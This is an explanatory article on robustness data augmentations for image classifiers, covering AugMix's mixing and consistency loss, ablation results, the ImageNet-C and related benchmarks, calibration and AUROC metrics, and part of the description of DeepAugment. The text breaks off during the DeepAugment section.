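# AugMix, DeepAugment and PixMix: robustness augmentations and their effects on clean accuracy, calibration and anomaly detection

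## Corruptions, renditions and the measures used to judge a classifier

AugMix, DeepAugment and PixMix are data augmentation methods for image classifiers. They alter training images but keep the labels, so that the model learns from more varied inputs. They appeared in 2019, 2020 and 2021 respectively, and Dan Hendrycks is the first author of all three papers. AugMix blends the results of simple operations such as rotation, DeepAugment distorts images by passing them through perturbed neural networks, and PixMix mixes photographs with fractals and similar pictures. All three aim to make classifiers more robust, so that they still recognize a dog when the photograph is blurred, noisy or full of snow, or when the dog is a cartoon.

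Changing the training images can also affect a model's accuracy on ordinary photographs, how closely its confidence matches how often it is right, and its ability to flag images that belong to none of the training classes. Each of these has its own measure, and the measures are easy to confuse.

### What a classifier learns, and where it fails

An image classifier is a function $f$ that takes an image $x$ and returns one label from a fixed list of $K$ classes. The neural networks in question compute one number per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities:

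$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The model predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. During training, an optimizer adjusts the network's weights until the network assigns high probability to the correct labels of a large set of photographs. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images, from the same source as the training photographs, that the network labels correctly, and clean error is the share it labels incorrectly.

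This procedure does not determine how the network handles images from other sources. Distribution shift is any systematic difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is tested on. One kind of shift is a corruption, which is a non-adversarial degradation such as noise, fog or JPEG compression. Another is a rendition, which is a depiction of an object other than a photograph of it, such as a painting, an origami figure or a toy.

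*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) cites *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) as showing that the error of modern classifiers rises from 22% on the usual ImageNet test set to 64% on ImageNet-C, a corrupted copy of that set. The benchmark's tables give slightly different numbers for ResNet-50, the 50-layer network used in many of the later experiments. Its clean error is 23.9%, and multiplying out its scores on the separate corruptions gives an error of about 61% on the corrupted images.

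At the time, people recognised degraded images much better than neural networks did. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, showed such images to volunteers for 200 milliseconds each and gave the same images to three well-known networks. The volunteers were more robust to nearly all of the twelve manipulations. One network, ResNet-152, labelled almost every heavily noisy image "bottle", whatever the object was.

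Researchers are less sure why the networks fail. A common hypothesis, which Hendrycks and colleagues repeat in the AugMix paper, is that networks rely on high-frequency correlations, meaning fine, pixel-scale detail that happens to predict the label in the training photographs and that noise or blur destroys. Others have blamed a bias toward texture over shape. The paper *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) lists both explanations, along with one based on the thickness of the boundary between classes, and notes that several assumptions about such biases did not hold up in large-scale evaluations.

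For a set of corruptions $C$ and test data drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\right]$$

Corruption robustness is how often, on average, a classifier still labels a test image correctly after a randomly chosen corruption is applied. Adversarial robustness concerns the worst case, in which an attacker searches for the small change to the pixels that most harms one particular network's performance.

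### The test sets

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each contain 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all in colour and 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes and CIFAR-100 has 100. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images, and its 50,000 validation images serve as the test set.

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions to those validation images:

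- noise: Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light) and impulse noise (as from bit errors)
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions comes at five severities, so every photograph has 75 corrupted versions. Some corruptions also vary between images at the same severity. For example, each image gets its own fog pattern. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C are built the same way from the CIFAR test sets. Other sets often used alongside these include ImageNet-R, which contains renditions, and ImageNet-C-bar, which contains a second selection of corruptions.

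The 15 test corruptions must stay out of the training data, because a good score on a corruption seen in training is little evidence of how a network will handle a new one, which is what the benchmark measures. Geirhos and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50 on distorted images sorted into 16 broad classes. The networks surpassed human observers on the exact distortion they had trained on, but a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels) fell to chance, or 6.25%, on uniform noise, which looks much the same to a person. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions for tuning, including speckle noise and spatter, so that researchers need not tune on the test itself.

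The boundary between training distortions and test corruptions is not sharp. The same protocol allows training with other distortions, such as uniform noise, even though uniform noise is closely related to Gaussian noise. *PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) compares noise-based augmentations separately because they sometimes nearly overlap with the test corruptions.

The rule is now almost impossible to enforce for models trained on images scraped from the web. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched the web-scale dataset LAION-400M and easily found images resembling the ImageNet-C corruptions, since the web is full of blurred and compressed pictures. High scores on ImageNet-C may therefore reflect exposure to similar images rather than generalization. Their replacement benchmark uses six highly artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic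 of other pictures, and still separates models whose ImageNet-C scores have plateaued. When 19 volunteers took a laboratory version of the test, the best models matched or beat the best volunteers, reversing the older comparison between models and people.

Ordinary corruptions can still harm current models. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six industry-scale models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of everyday change, including JPEG compression and brightness, and found the models generally non-robust. It measured how far an edit moves the embedding, the vector of numbers that such a model uses to represent an image, and also found that classifiers using these embeddings became less accurate. A model can have this weakness even if it scores well on ImageNet-C.

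### Mean corruption error

Some corruptions are harder than others, and a plain average of error rates would let the hard ones dominate. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of AlexNet, an early deep network from 2012 that serves purely as a yardstick. Let $E_{s,c}^{f}$ be the error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^{f} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}}$$

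and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values. Take Gaussian noise. AlexNet's error, averaged over the five severities, is 88.6%. ResNet-50's is about 70.9%, so its corruption error is 70.9 / 88.6, or 80%. On brightness ResNet-50 errs only about 32% of the time, but AlexNet also finds brightness easier, at 56.5%, and the corruption error comes to 57%. Averaged over all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7%.

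An mCE of 76.7% on ImageNet-C means that the network makes about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet, averaged over the corruptions. It does not mean that the network mislabels 76.7% of the images. On CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, researchers skip the division by AlexNet's error rate, so the figure is an ordinary error rate.

Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. An ordinary ResNet-50 with a clean error of 23.9% has an mCE of 76.7% in the original benchmark paper, 80.6% in the AugMix paper and 78.2% in the PixMix paper. The largest difference, nearly four points, is as big as some of the gains reported for new methods, so it is safer to compare a method with the baseline in the same table.

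ImageNet-P and its CIFAR counterparts are used to measure how stable a classifier's predictions are. They contain short sequences in which an image gradually changes, for instance by growing brighter. The flip probability is the chance that two neighbouring frames receive different predicted labels, whether or not either label is correct. The mean flip rate (mFR) is this probability divided by AlexNet's, averaged over ten kinds of change.

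### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. In the definition of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, if a calibrated model makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 of them should be correct. The RMS calibration error is the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy. Write $C$ for the confidence, $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted label and $Y$ for the true one:

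$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_C\left[\big(\mathbb{P}(Y=\hat{Y}\mid C=c) - c\big)^2\right]}$$

A finite test set seldom has many predictions at exactly the same confidence, so in practice researchers sort the predictions by confidence and cut them into groups, or bins, $B_1, \dots, B_b$. With $n$ predictions in total, the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{b} \frac{|B_i|}{n}\,\big(\mathrm{acc}(B_i) - \mathrm{conf}(B_i)\big)^2}$$

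where acc and conf are the accuracy and the average confidence within a bin.

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions with 90% confidence, of which 80 are right, and another 100 with 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The first bin has a gap of 0.1 and the second has none, so the RMS calibration error is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.1^2 + 0.5 \times 0^2} = \sqrt{0.005} \approx 0.071$, or about 7.1%. Guo and colleagues use the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the absolute gaps and would give 5% here. The RMS error is higher because squaring gives large gaps more weight.

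The choice of bins affects the measured calibration error. Nguyen and O'Connor (2015), in *Posterior calibration and exploratory analysis for natural language processing models*, proposed bins with equal numbers of predictions, because confidences tend to crowd near the extremes and bins of equal width leave too few cases in the middle. The AugMix and PixMix papers also use bins with equal numbers of predictions. Nguyen and O'Connor also warn that bins that are too large make calibration look better than it is, that bins that are too small make it look worse, and that no one has a fair rule for choosing the size.

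Calibration error does not measure accuracy. A classifier that guesses at random among ten equally common classes and always reports a confidence close to 10% is useless, but its calibration error is near zero because it is right about 10% of the time. A more accurate classifier can also be worse calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, an old 5-layer network design, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, whereas LeNet's confidence and accuracy nearly agreed.

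Temperature scaling can change calibration without changing accuracy. It rescales all the logits by a single number chosen on held-out data, which makes the probabilities flatter or sharper. The largest logit stays the largest, so every predicted label stays the same. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports results with and without this step, because a general tendency towards over- or underconfidence can hide other differences in calibration between models. When an augmentation method improves calibration, it is therefore useful to check how much of the gain temperature scaling alone would have produced.

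### The Brier score

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. It splits into two parts, as Nguyen and O'Connor set out for yes-or-no predictions and the AugMix paper applies to a classifier's top prediction:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_C\left[(a_C - C)^2\right]}_{\text{squared RMS calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_C\left[a_C(1-a_C)\right]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

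Here $a_C$ is the accuracy among predictions with confidence $C$. The refinement term is small when the predictions at each confidence level are nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

In the example with 200 predictions, the squared calibration error is 0.005 and the refinement is $0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.20$. The Brier score is their sum, 0.205, so perfect recalibration of this model would lower it only to 0.20.

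Like calibration error, the top-prediction form of the Brier score can favor a random guesser over a more accurate model. The guesser's calibration error is zero and its refinement is $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$, which beats the other model's 0.205 even though that model is right 70% of the time. *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019) shows why by decomposing the score further. Refinement equals $\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})$, where $\bar{p}$ is the overall accuracy, minus a term for how well the confidence separates right from wrong predictions. The quantity $\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})$ is largest at an accuracy of 50% and falls on both sides, so a model that is nearly always wrong scores well if its confidence is equally low. Versions of the score that compare the whole list of class probabilities with the true label do not have this problem, but the top-prediction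 version should be reported together with accuracy.

### Anomaly detection and AUROC

Anomaly detection, which many papers call out-of-distribution detection, means flagging inputs that belong to none of the training classes. It differs from robustness, which requires the correct label for a corrupted input, such as "dog" for a blurred photo of a dog. An animal classifier given a photo of a house number has no correct label to choose, so it should flag the photo.

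A detector needs a score that is higher for anomalies. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, took the simplest candidate, the negative of the classifier's confidence. They also explained why plain accuracy is a poor way to judge a detector. If 99 of 100 inputs are normal, a detector that never raises a flag is 99% accurate. They used the AUROC instead, the area under a curve that plots true positives against false positives as the threshold for a flag varies. It has a direct interpretation:

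$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \mathbb{P}\big(s(x_{\text{anomaly}}) > s(x_{\text{normal}})\big)$$

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random anomaly gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal image. Chance is 50% and perfect detection is 100%.

Suppose a classifier has confidences of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 on three normal images, and 0.70 and 0.50 on two anomalies. Pairing each anomaly with each normal image gives six pairs. The anomaly has the lower confidence in five of them, all except 0.70 against 0.60, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%.

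AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas calibration depends on their values. Halving every confidence in the example would leave the AUROC at 83% but greatly change the calibration. Hendrycks and Gimpel report that a classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, which makes no sense as a probability. The AUROC for telling noise from digits was still 90%, because the confidence on real digits was usually higher. AUROC also does not account for how rare anomalies are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when anomalies are scarce.

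### The methods that serve as comparisons

The experiments on AugMix, DeepAugment and PixMix set them against an overlapping group of older techniques.

- Cutout blanks out a randomly placed patch of each training image.
- Mixup trains on pixel-by-pixel weighted averages of two images, with their labels averaged in the same proportion.
- CutMix pastes a patch of one training image into another and mixes the two labels according to the share of pixels from each.
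- AutoAugment searches for the combinations of image operations that give the highest accuracy on a validation set.
- Stylized ImageNet (SIN) trains on ordinary images together with copies that a style-transfer network has repainted.
- Outlier Exposure trains the network to be uncertain on a collection of outlier images, which is distinct from the anomalies in the test.
- Adversarial training uses images with small pixel changes computed to make the current network fail.

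### Whether robustness is a separate property

A classifier that makes fewer mistakes on all images will also have a lower mCE, so mCE may not measure robustness separately from general accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich's original benchmark paper therefore added the Relative mCE, which subtracts each model's clean error from its error on corrupted images and divides the result by the same difference for AlexNet. A value above 100% means that corruption reduces the model's accuracy more than it reduces AlexNet's.

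| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9% | 122.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |

ResNet-50's mCE is 23 points better than AlexNet's, but its error rises about as much between clean and corrupted images, by roughly 37 points compared with 35 for AlexNet, based on the paper's figures. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that gains in corruption robustness up to that point were "mostly explained by accuracy improvements". But the last two rows show that DenseNet-121 is less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images and still does better on corrupted ones, so clean accuracy does not fully determine corruption robustness.

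The same ambiguity arises with newer models. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) applies the mCE to models that answer questions about images, using 49 corruptions and a newer reference model in place of AlexNet. Models with high baseline accuracy again tend to have lower mCE, but the ranking changes when models are compared by how much of their score they lose relative to how much the images contribute to it.

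The same problem is more acute for augmentation methods, because changing how one network is trained can change both its clean accuracy and its robustness. If a method built for robustness also raises clean accuracy, it is unclear whether robustness is a separate property or the method has simply produced a better classifier.

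## AugMix: mixing chains of simple image operations

AugMix distorts a photograph in several random ways, averages the results with the original, and trains the network to give similar predictions on the original and the altered versions. Networks tend to memorize the particular distortions they train on, which is a known weakness of data augmentation, so Hendrycks and colleagues designed AugMix to produce images that are too varied to memorize but still recognizable.

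### Building one training image

AugMix uses nine simple operations. Five change the image's geometry: rotation, horizontal and vertical translation, and horizontal and vertical shear, which slants the image. The other four change its colours. Posterize keeps fewer levels of each colour, solarize inverts the brightest pixels, equalize spreads the brightness values evenly, and autocontrast stretches them to fill the whole range.

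After the usual random cropping and flipping, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Draw three operations at random, each with a random strength, and keep the first one, two or all three with equal probability. Apply them one after another to the photograph. This sequence is a chain.
2. Build two more chains in the same way, each starting from the original photograph.
3. Draw three weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$ that add up to 1 from a Dirichlet distribution. With the default setting, $\alpha = 1$, every such combination is equally likely. Average the outputs of the three chains pixel by pixel with these weights.
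4. Draw a number $m$ between 0 and 1 from a Beta distribution, which is uniform at the default setting, and blend the average with the original photograph.

The result is

$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x_{\text{orig}} + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\mathrm{chain}_i(x_{\text{orig}})$$

Suppose AugMix applies three chains to a photograph of a dog. The first only rotates it, the second translates and then posterizes it, and the third shears, equalizes and solarizes it. If the sampled weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and $m$ is 0.4, the final image is 40% original photograph, 30% first chain, 18% second chain and 12% third chain.

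One pixel on the dog's white ear has a value of 200 on a scale from 0 to 255. The rotation moves dark background with a value of 40 to that position, and the other two chains have values of 96 and 60 there. The weighted average of the chains is 0.5 × 40 + 0.3 × 96 + 0.2 × 60 = 60.8, and the final value is 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 60.8, or about 116. In the full image, the dog stays visible under fainter, displaced and recoloured copies of itself.

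The original photograph makes up half of the mixture on average. But the mixing weight $m$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so the original's share is below 10% in one image out of ten.

### Why AugMix mixes short chains

AugMix runs several short chains side by side instead of one long chain, because each operation acts on the output of the one before and the damage accumulates. In a photo of a dog, a rotation and a shear can push half the animal out of the frame, and solarizing and posterizing can make the rest unrecognizable. Each pixel of the AugMix result lies within the range of its values in the original and the three chain outputs, and the original remains visible unless its weight $m$ is close to zero. Short chains still provide plenty of variety, since nine operations allow 9 + 81 + 729 = 819 sequences for a single chain, before the strengths and weights vary.

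Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, measured how far several augmentation methods move images from the originals. On CIFAR-100, AugMix produced the densest concentration of images close to the originals. They offer a theory of why this helps. If the loss is low for all images in a small region around each training image, it is also low for a region of network weights around the trained ones. Such a "flat minimum" gives a tighter bound on error under distribution shift.

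The theory is suggestive, but its central assumption, that an augmentation can produce every image within some distance of the original, doesn't strictly hold for AugMix. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, while AugMix varies at most about a dozen continuous quantities (nine strengths, two free chain weights and $m$), so it cannot produce all of those images.

The choice of operations also matters. AugMix takes its operations from AutoAugment but leaves out contrast, color, brightness, sharpness and Cutout because these may overlap with the corruptions in ImageNet-C. It also uses no noise or blur. The separation is not perfect, because AugMix keeps autocontrast, which also changes an image's contrast. Some image operations can change the correct label, which the paper calls manifold intrusion. For example, replacing one bird's color histogram with another's may turn the image into a picture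 of a different species.

In the documentation for its version of AugMix, MosaicML suggests a set of operations that includes overlapping ones such as contrast and brightness, and warns that this set is incompatible with testing on CIFAR-10-C or ImageNet-C.

### The consistency loss

For each photograph, AugMix makes two altered versions, and the network predicts class probabilities for all three images. Call the predictions $p_{\text{orig}}$, $p_{\text{augmix1}}$ and $p_{\text{augmix2}}$. With $y$ as the correct label, the training loss is

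$$\mathcal{L}(p_{\text{orig}}, y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_{\text{orig}};\, p_{\text{augmix1}};\, p_{\text{augmix2}})$$

The term $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary classification loss, cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the three predictions agree and grows as they differ. To compute it, take the average prediction $M$ and then the mean Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the three predictions from it:

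$$\mathrm{JS} = \frac{1}{3}\Big(\mathrm{KL}[p_{\text{orig}}\,\|\,M] + \mathrm{KL}[p_{\text{augmix1}}\,\|\,M] + \mathrm{KL}[p_{\text{augmix2}}\,\|\,M]\Big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,M] = \sum_j p_j \ln\frac{p_j}{M_j}$$

Suppose there are two classes, dog and cat, and the network predicts (0.9, 0.1) for the clean photograph and (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5) for the altered ones. The average is $M$ = (0.7, 0.3). The three KL terms are:

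- clean photograph: 0.9 ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.116
- first altered version: 0, because the prediction equals the average
- second altered version: 0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.087

Their mean is about 0.068 nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.

The loss multiplies this small number by a weight $\lambda$. Wightman (2020) sets $\lambda$ to 12 in a port of the loss, citing the official ImageNet script as its basis. The consistency term in the example therefore contributes 12 × 0.068, or about 0.81. If "dog" is correct, the classification loss on the clean photograph is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. The network can then reduce its loss far more by making the three predictions agree than by raising the probability of "dog" for the clean photograph.

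In Wightman's port, the classification term compares the label only with the prediction for the clean photograph. The altered images affect training only through the consistency term, which pulls the predictions for all three images together. A network that gave the same answer to every image would minimize the consistency term, but the classification term rules this out.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose the Jensen-Shannon divergence partly because it is bounded, whereas the KL divergence between two predictions can grow without limit. It measures how much information a class label drawn from one of the three predictions gives, on average, about which prediction it came from. Because there are only three predictions to distinguish, it cannot exceed ln 3, or about 1.10, regardless of the number of classes. Comparing the clean photograph with only one altered version worked less well, and adding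 a third altered version helped only marginally.

The loss triples the number of images the network processes in each step, and making the altered images also takes time. The AugMix paper describes the added computation as limited, but MosaicML found that the augmentation without the loss made training 1.1 to 10 times as long, depending on the hardware and the model.

### Which components reduce the error

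Hendrycks and colleagues tested the components separately with a Wide ResNet, a ResNet variant with more channels per layer. The table gives the network's average error on the corrupted CIFAR test sets. "Random chains" applies one randomly chosen chain of the permitted operations to each image, without mixing.

| Training method | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-100-C error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9% | 53.3% |
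| AutoAugment, overlapping operations removed | 23.9% | 49.6% |
| Random chains | 17.0% | 43.6% |
| Random chains and consistency loss | 14.7% | 40.8% |
| Mixing, no consistency loss | 13.1% | 39.8% |
| Mixing and consistency loss (AugMix) | 11.2% | 35.9% |

Random chains contribute the most to AugMix's improvement on CIFAR-10-C, accounting for 9.9 of the 15.7 points by which error falls. Adding only mixing to the chains lowers error by another 3.9 points, adding only the consistency loss lowers it by 2.3, and adding both lowers it by 5.8. On CIFAR-100-C, adding both lowers error by 7.7 points, more than the 6.6-point sum of their separate gains. Some of the benefit credited to the loss may come from the extra images processed per step, since the comparison does not hold computation equal.

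More mixing doesn't always help. Adding Mixup to AugMix raised the CIFAR-10-C error from 11.2% to 13.3%. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest manifold intrusion as a possible cause.

The overall gain is not specific to the Wide ResNet. With the same settings throughout, AugMix lowered the average error across four network designs from 29.0% to 12.5% on CIFAR-10-C and from 55.6% to 38.3% on CIFAR-100-C. The best competing method on CIFAR-10-C was Mixup, at 23.5%.

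### Results on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P

The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with each method. One of the methods, Patch Uniform, adds random noise to one patch of each image. Lower is better in both columns. The mean flip rate (mFR) measures how unstable predictions are on ImageNet-P.

| Training method | ImageNet-C mCE | ImageNet-P mFR |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.6% | 57.2% |
| Random chains | 76.1% | 52.2% |
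| Patch Uniform | 74.3% | 45.3% |
| Stylized ImageNet (SIN) | 73.3% | 55.0% |
| AutoAugment, overlapping operations removed | 72.7% | 51.7% |
| AugMix | 68.4% | 37.4% |
| AugMix and SIN | 64.9% | 38.9% |

On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowers the mCE by 12.2 points, and its clean error is slightly lower than the baseline's. Random chains account for only 4.5 of those points and do worse than AutoAugment's searched combinations, although they did much better than AutoAugment on CIFAR-10-C. Mixing and the consistency loss therefore matter more on ImageNet than the CIFAR ablation suggests.

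The rows also differ in training length. The AugMix and AutoAugment networks trained for 180 epochs, or passes through the training data, while the usual recipe for ResNet-50 at the time used 90. The longer training could explain part of AugMix's gain over standard training, but not its 4.3-point lead over AutoAugment.

AugMix lowers corruption error on all 15 corruptions, but unevenly. The error falls from 79% to 58% on contrast and from 84% to 66% on motion blur, but only from 65% to 58% on brightness and from 75% to 67% on fog.

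The drop in the flip rate, from 57.2% to 37.4%, is less surprising, because the consistency loss directly trains the network to make stable predictions. ImageNet-P also includes sequences of gradually shifting or rotating images, and translation and rotation are among AugMix's training operations. This overlap cannot explain the whole result, because the flip rate also fell from 62% to 30% on motion blur and from 66% to 38% on snow. On Gaussian noise, Patch Uniform had a lower flip rate than AugMix, 32% against 46%, after training on a similar kind of noise.

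In the official code repository, Hendrycks and colleagues list an mCE of 65.3% for the ResNet-50 weights they released, about three points better than the 68.4% in the paper. Training length does not explain the gap, since both networks trained for 180 epochs. Their clean accuracy is also nearly the same. The score of an ordinary ResNet-50 also varies by nearly four points between papers. Differences in how researchers prepared the corrupted images may explain both gaps, though this is a guess. The 12.2-point gain in the paper's own table is a safer figure than the 15.3 points obtained by comparing 65.3% with the paper's baseline of 80.6%.

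### Sensitivity to high frequencies

Any image is a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies. Low frequencies carry gradual changes, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and high frequencies carry fine detail. The Fourier sensitivity test measures how badly each wave pattern disrupts a network. Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, describe it as follows. Let $U_{i,j}$ be a single wave pattern, scaled to a norm of 1. For a test image $X$, form

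$$\tilde{X}_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

where $v$ sets the strength of the pattern and $r$ is randomly $+1$ or $-1$. The researcher adds the same pattern to many test images, records the network's error and repeats this for every frequency. The result is a heat map with low frequencies at the centre and high frequencies toward the edges.

Hendrycks and colleagues made such maps for Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. The standard network was robust to low-frequency patterns, but its error exceeded 80% at high frequencies. Cutout changed this little. The AugMix network remained robust at low frequencies and made far fewer errors at middle and high frequencies.

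This fits the hypothesis that ordinary networks rely on fine detail and that AugMix makes them less dependent on it. Yin and colleagues showed that such detail helps to predict the label. They removed the low frequencies from ImageNet pictures, leaving patterns nearly invisible to people, and networks trained and tested on these pictures still exceeded 50% accuracy. Training only for clean accuracy does not discourage a network from using a helpful signal, even one that noise or blur easily destroys.

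Making a network less sensitive to high frequencies can make it less robust to low-frequency corruptions. When Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with Gaussian noise, its accuracy rose from 54% to 83% on impulse noise but fell from 90% to 72% on fog and from 82% to 57% on contrast, two corruptions concentrated in low frequencies. AugMix seems to avoid this trade-off, since it improves performance on both fog and contrast in ImageNet-C.

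Frequency is still an incomplete explanation. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same frequency profile as fog, accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74% to 46%. If only frequency content mattered, the training should have helped. The heat map also shows only how a network reacts to an added pattern, and a network could tolerate that pattern while still using fine detail in undisturbed images. A map of one CIFAR-10 network also doesn't describe networks in general. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. They also improved accuracy on robustness tests by training networks to have different sensitivities, which is some evidence that frequency sensitivity affects robustness.

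### Resemblance to the test corruptions

AugMix's gains may instead come from its images resembling the test corruptions, even though none of those corruptions is among its operations. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, point out that overlaying shifted copies of an image resembles motion blur, and that solarizing adds bright pixels much as impulse noise does. Motion blur is one of the corruptions on which AugMix gains most.

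To test the idea, they trained a network on each of the 512 possible subsets of AugMix's nine operations. For each subset, they used the features of a separately trained network to measure the distance between a corruption and the most similar of 100,000 sampled augmentations. Smaller distances were associated with lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. They used only the closest sample because a network needs only a few similar examples. When they trained on a mix of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

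Mintun and colleagues then built CIFAR-10-C-bar and ImageNet-C-bar from corruptions chosen to be unlike the originals. AugMix's error was 11.1% on CIFAR-10-C and 16.0% on CIFAR-10-C-bar. Its plain error rate was 49.2% on ImageNet-C and 52.4% on ImageNet-C-bar. Some augmentation methods still beat ordinary training on the new corruptions, so similarity between the augmentations and the test corruptions does not explain all gains in robustness. But a score on ImageNet-C alone probably overstates how well AugMix handles an arbitrary new corruption.

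The thesis *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) compared AugMix with PRIME, a later augmentation method, and found that mixing itself brought both methods' training images closer to the test corruptions. PRIME's images came about twice as close as AugMix's, which may explain PRIME's better results on ImageNet-C. Mixing may thus help because it keeps the object recognizable and also happens to imitate blur and other corruptions.

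### Later uses of AugMix

AugMix's components remain in use. *Suppress and Diversify* describes augmentation as a dominant approach to corruption robustness and lists later methods that extend AugMix's mixing to image style, spatial distortions and frequencies. According to *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025), NoisyMix is the top method on the RobustBench leaderboard for corrupted CIFAR images. It combines AugMix and its consistency loss with a noisy form of Mixup applied to the network's internal features. So although adding ordinary Mixup to AugMix worked poorly, other ways of combining the two can work well.

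*Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) notes that AugMix alone does not protect against adversarial examples. It describes a variant, RobustAugMix, that replaces one of the two altered images in the consistency loss with an adversarial one. In earlier work on X-ray images, this variant resisted both noise and adversarial attacks, though it gave up some adversarial accuracy to keep accuracy on clean images high.

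## DeepAugment: distorting images with perturbed neural networks

DeepAugment passes each training photograph through a neural network with randomly altered internals and keeps the output image, whereas AugMix relies on nine hand-picked image operations. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method together with ImageNet-R, the test set of renditions. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021) contrasts it with the geometric and camera-based transformations of earlier methods.

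### Making the distorted copies

DeepAugment uses two existing image-to-image networks, which take in an image and return another. EDSR is a super-resolution model, which turns a small picture into a larger and sharper one. CAE is a compression model, which reduces an image to a compact code and rebuilds the picture from it. When they work normally, the output of both looks much like the input. The procedure runs as follows:

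1. Load the network's original weights and apply a random selection of distortions to them, such as negating, zeroing or transposing them.
2. Feed one photograph through the network. At different layers, apply random distortions to the activations, which are the intermediate values that one layer passes to the next. These distortions include flipping the activations, negating some of them, convolving them and zeroing a random share.
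3. Save the resulting image with the label of the original photograph.
4. Go on to the next photograph. With a probability of 5%, reload the original weights and draw new weight distortions. Otherwise keep the current ones.

One set of weight distortions therefore lasts for 20 photographs on average. The activation distortions change with every photograph, so two photographs that share altered weights are still distorted differently.

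The objects usually stay recognizable because a convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in the image. Suppose a filter has the weights 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and three neighbouring pixels have the values 40, 200 and 60. The filter outputs 125, but if the middle weight becomes zero, it outputs 25. This change applies across the whole image, so colours and surfaces can change drastically while the outlines stay roughly where they were.

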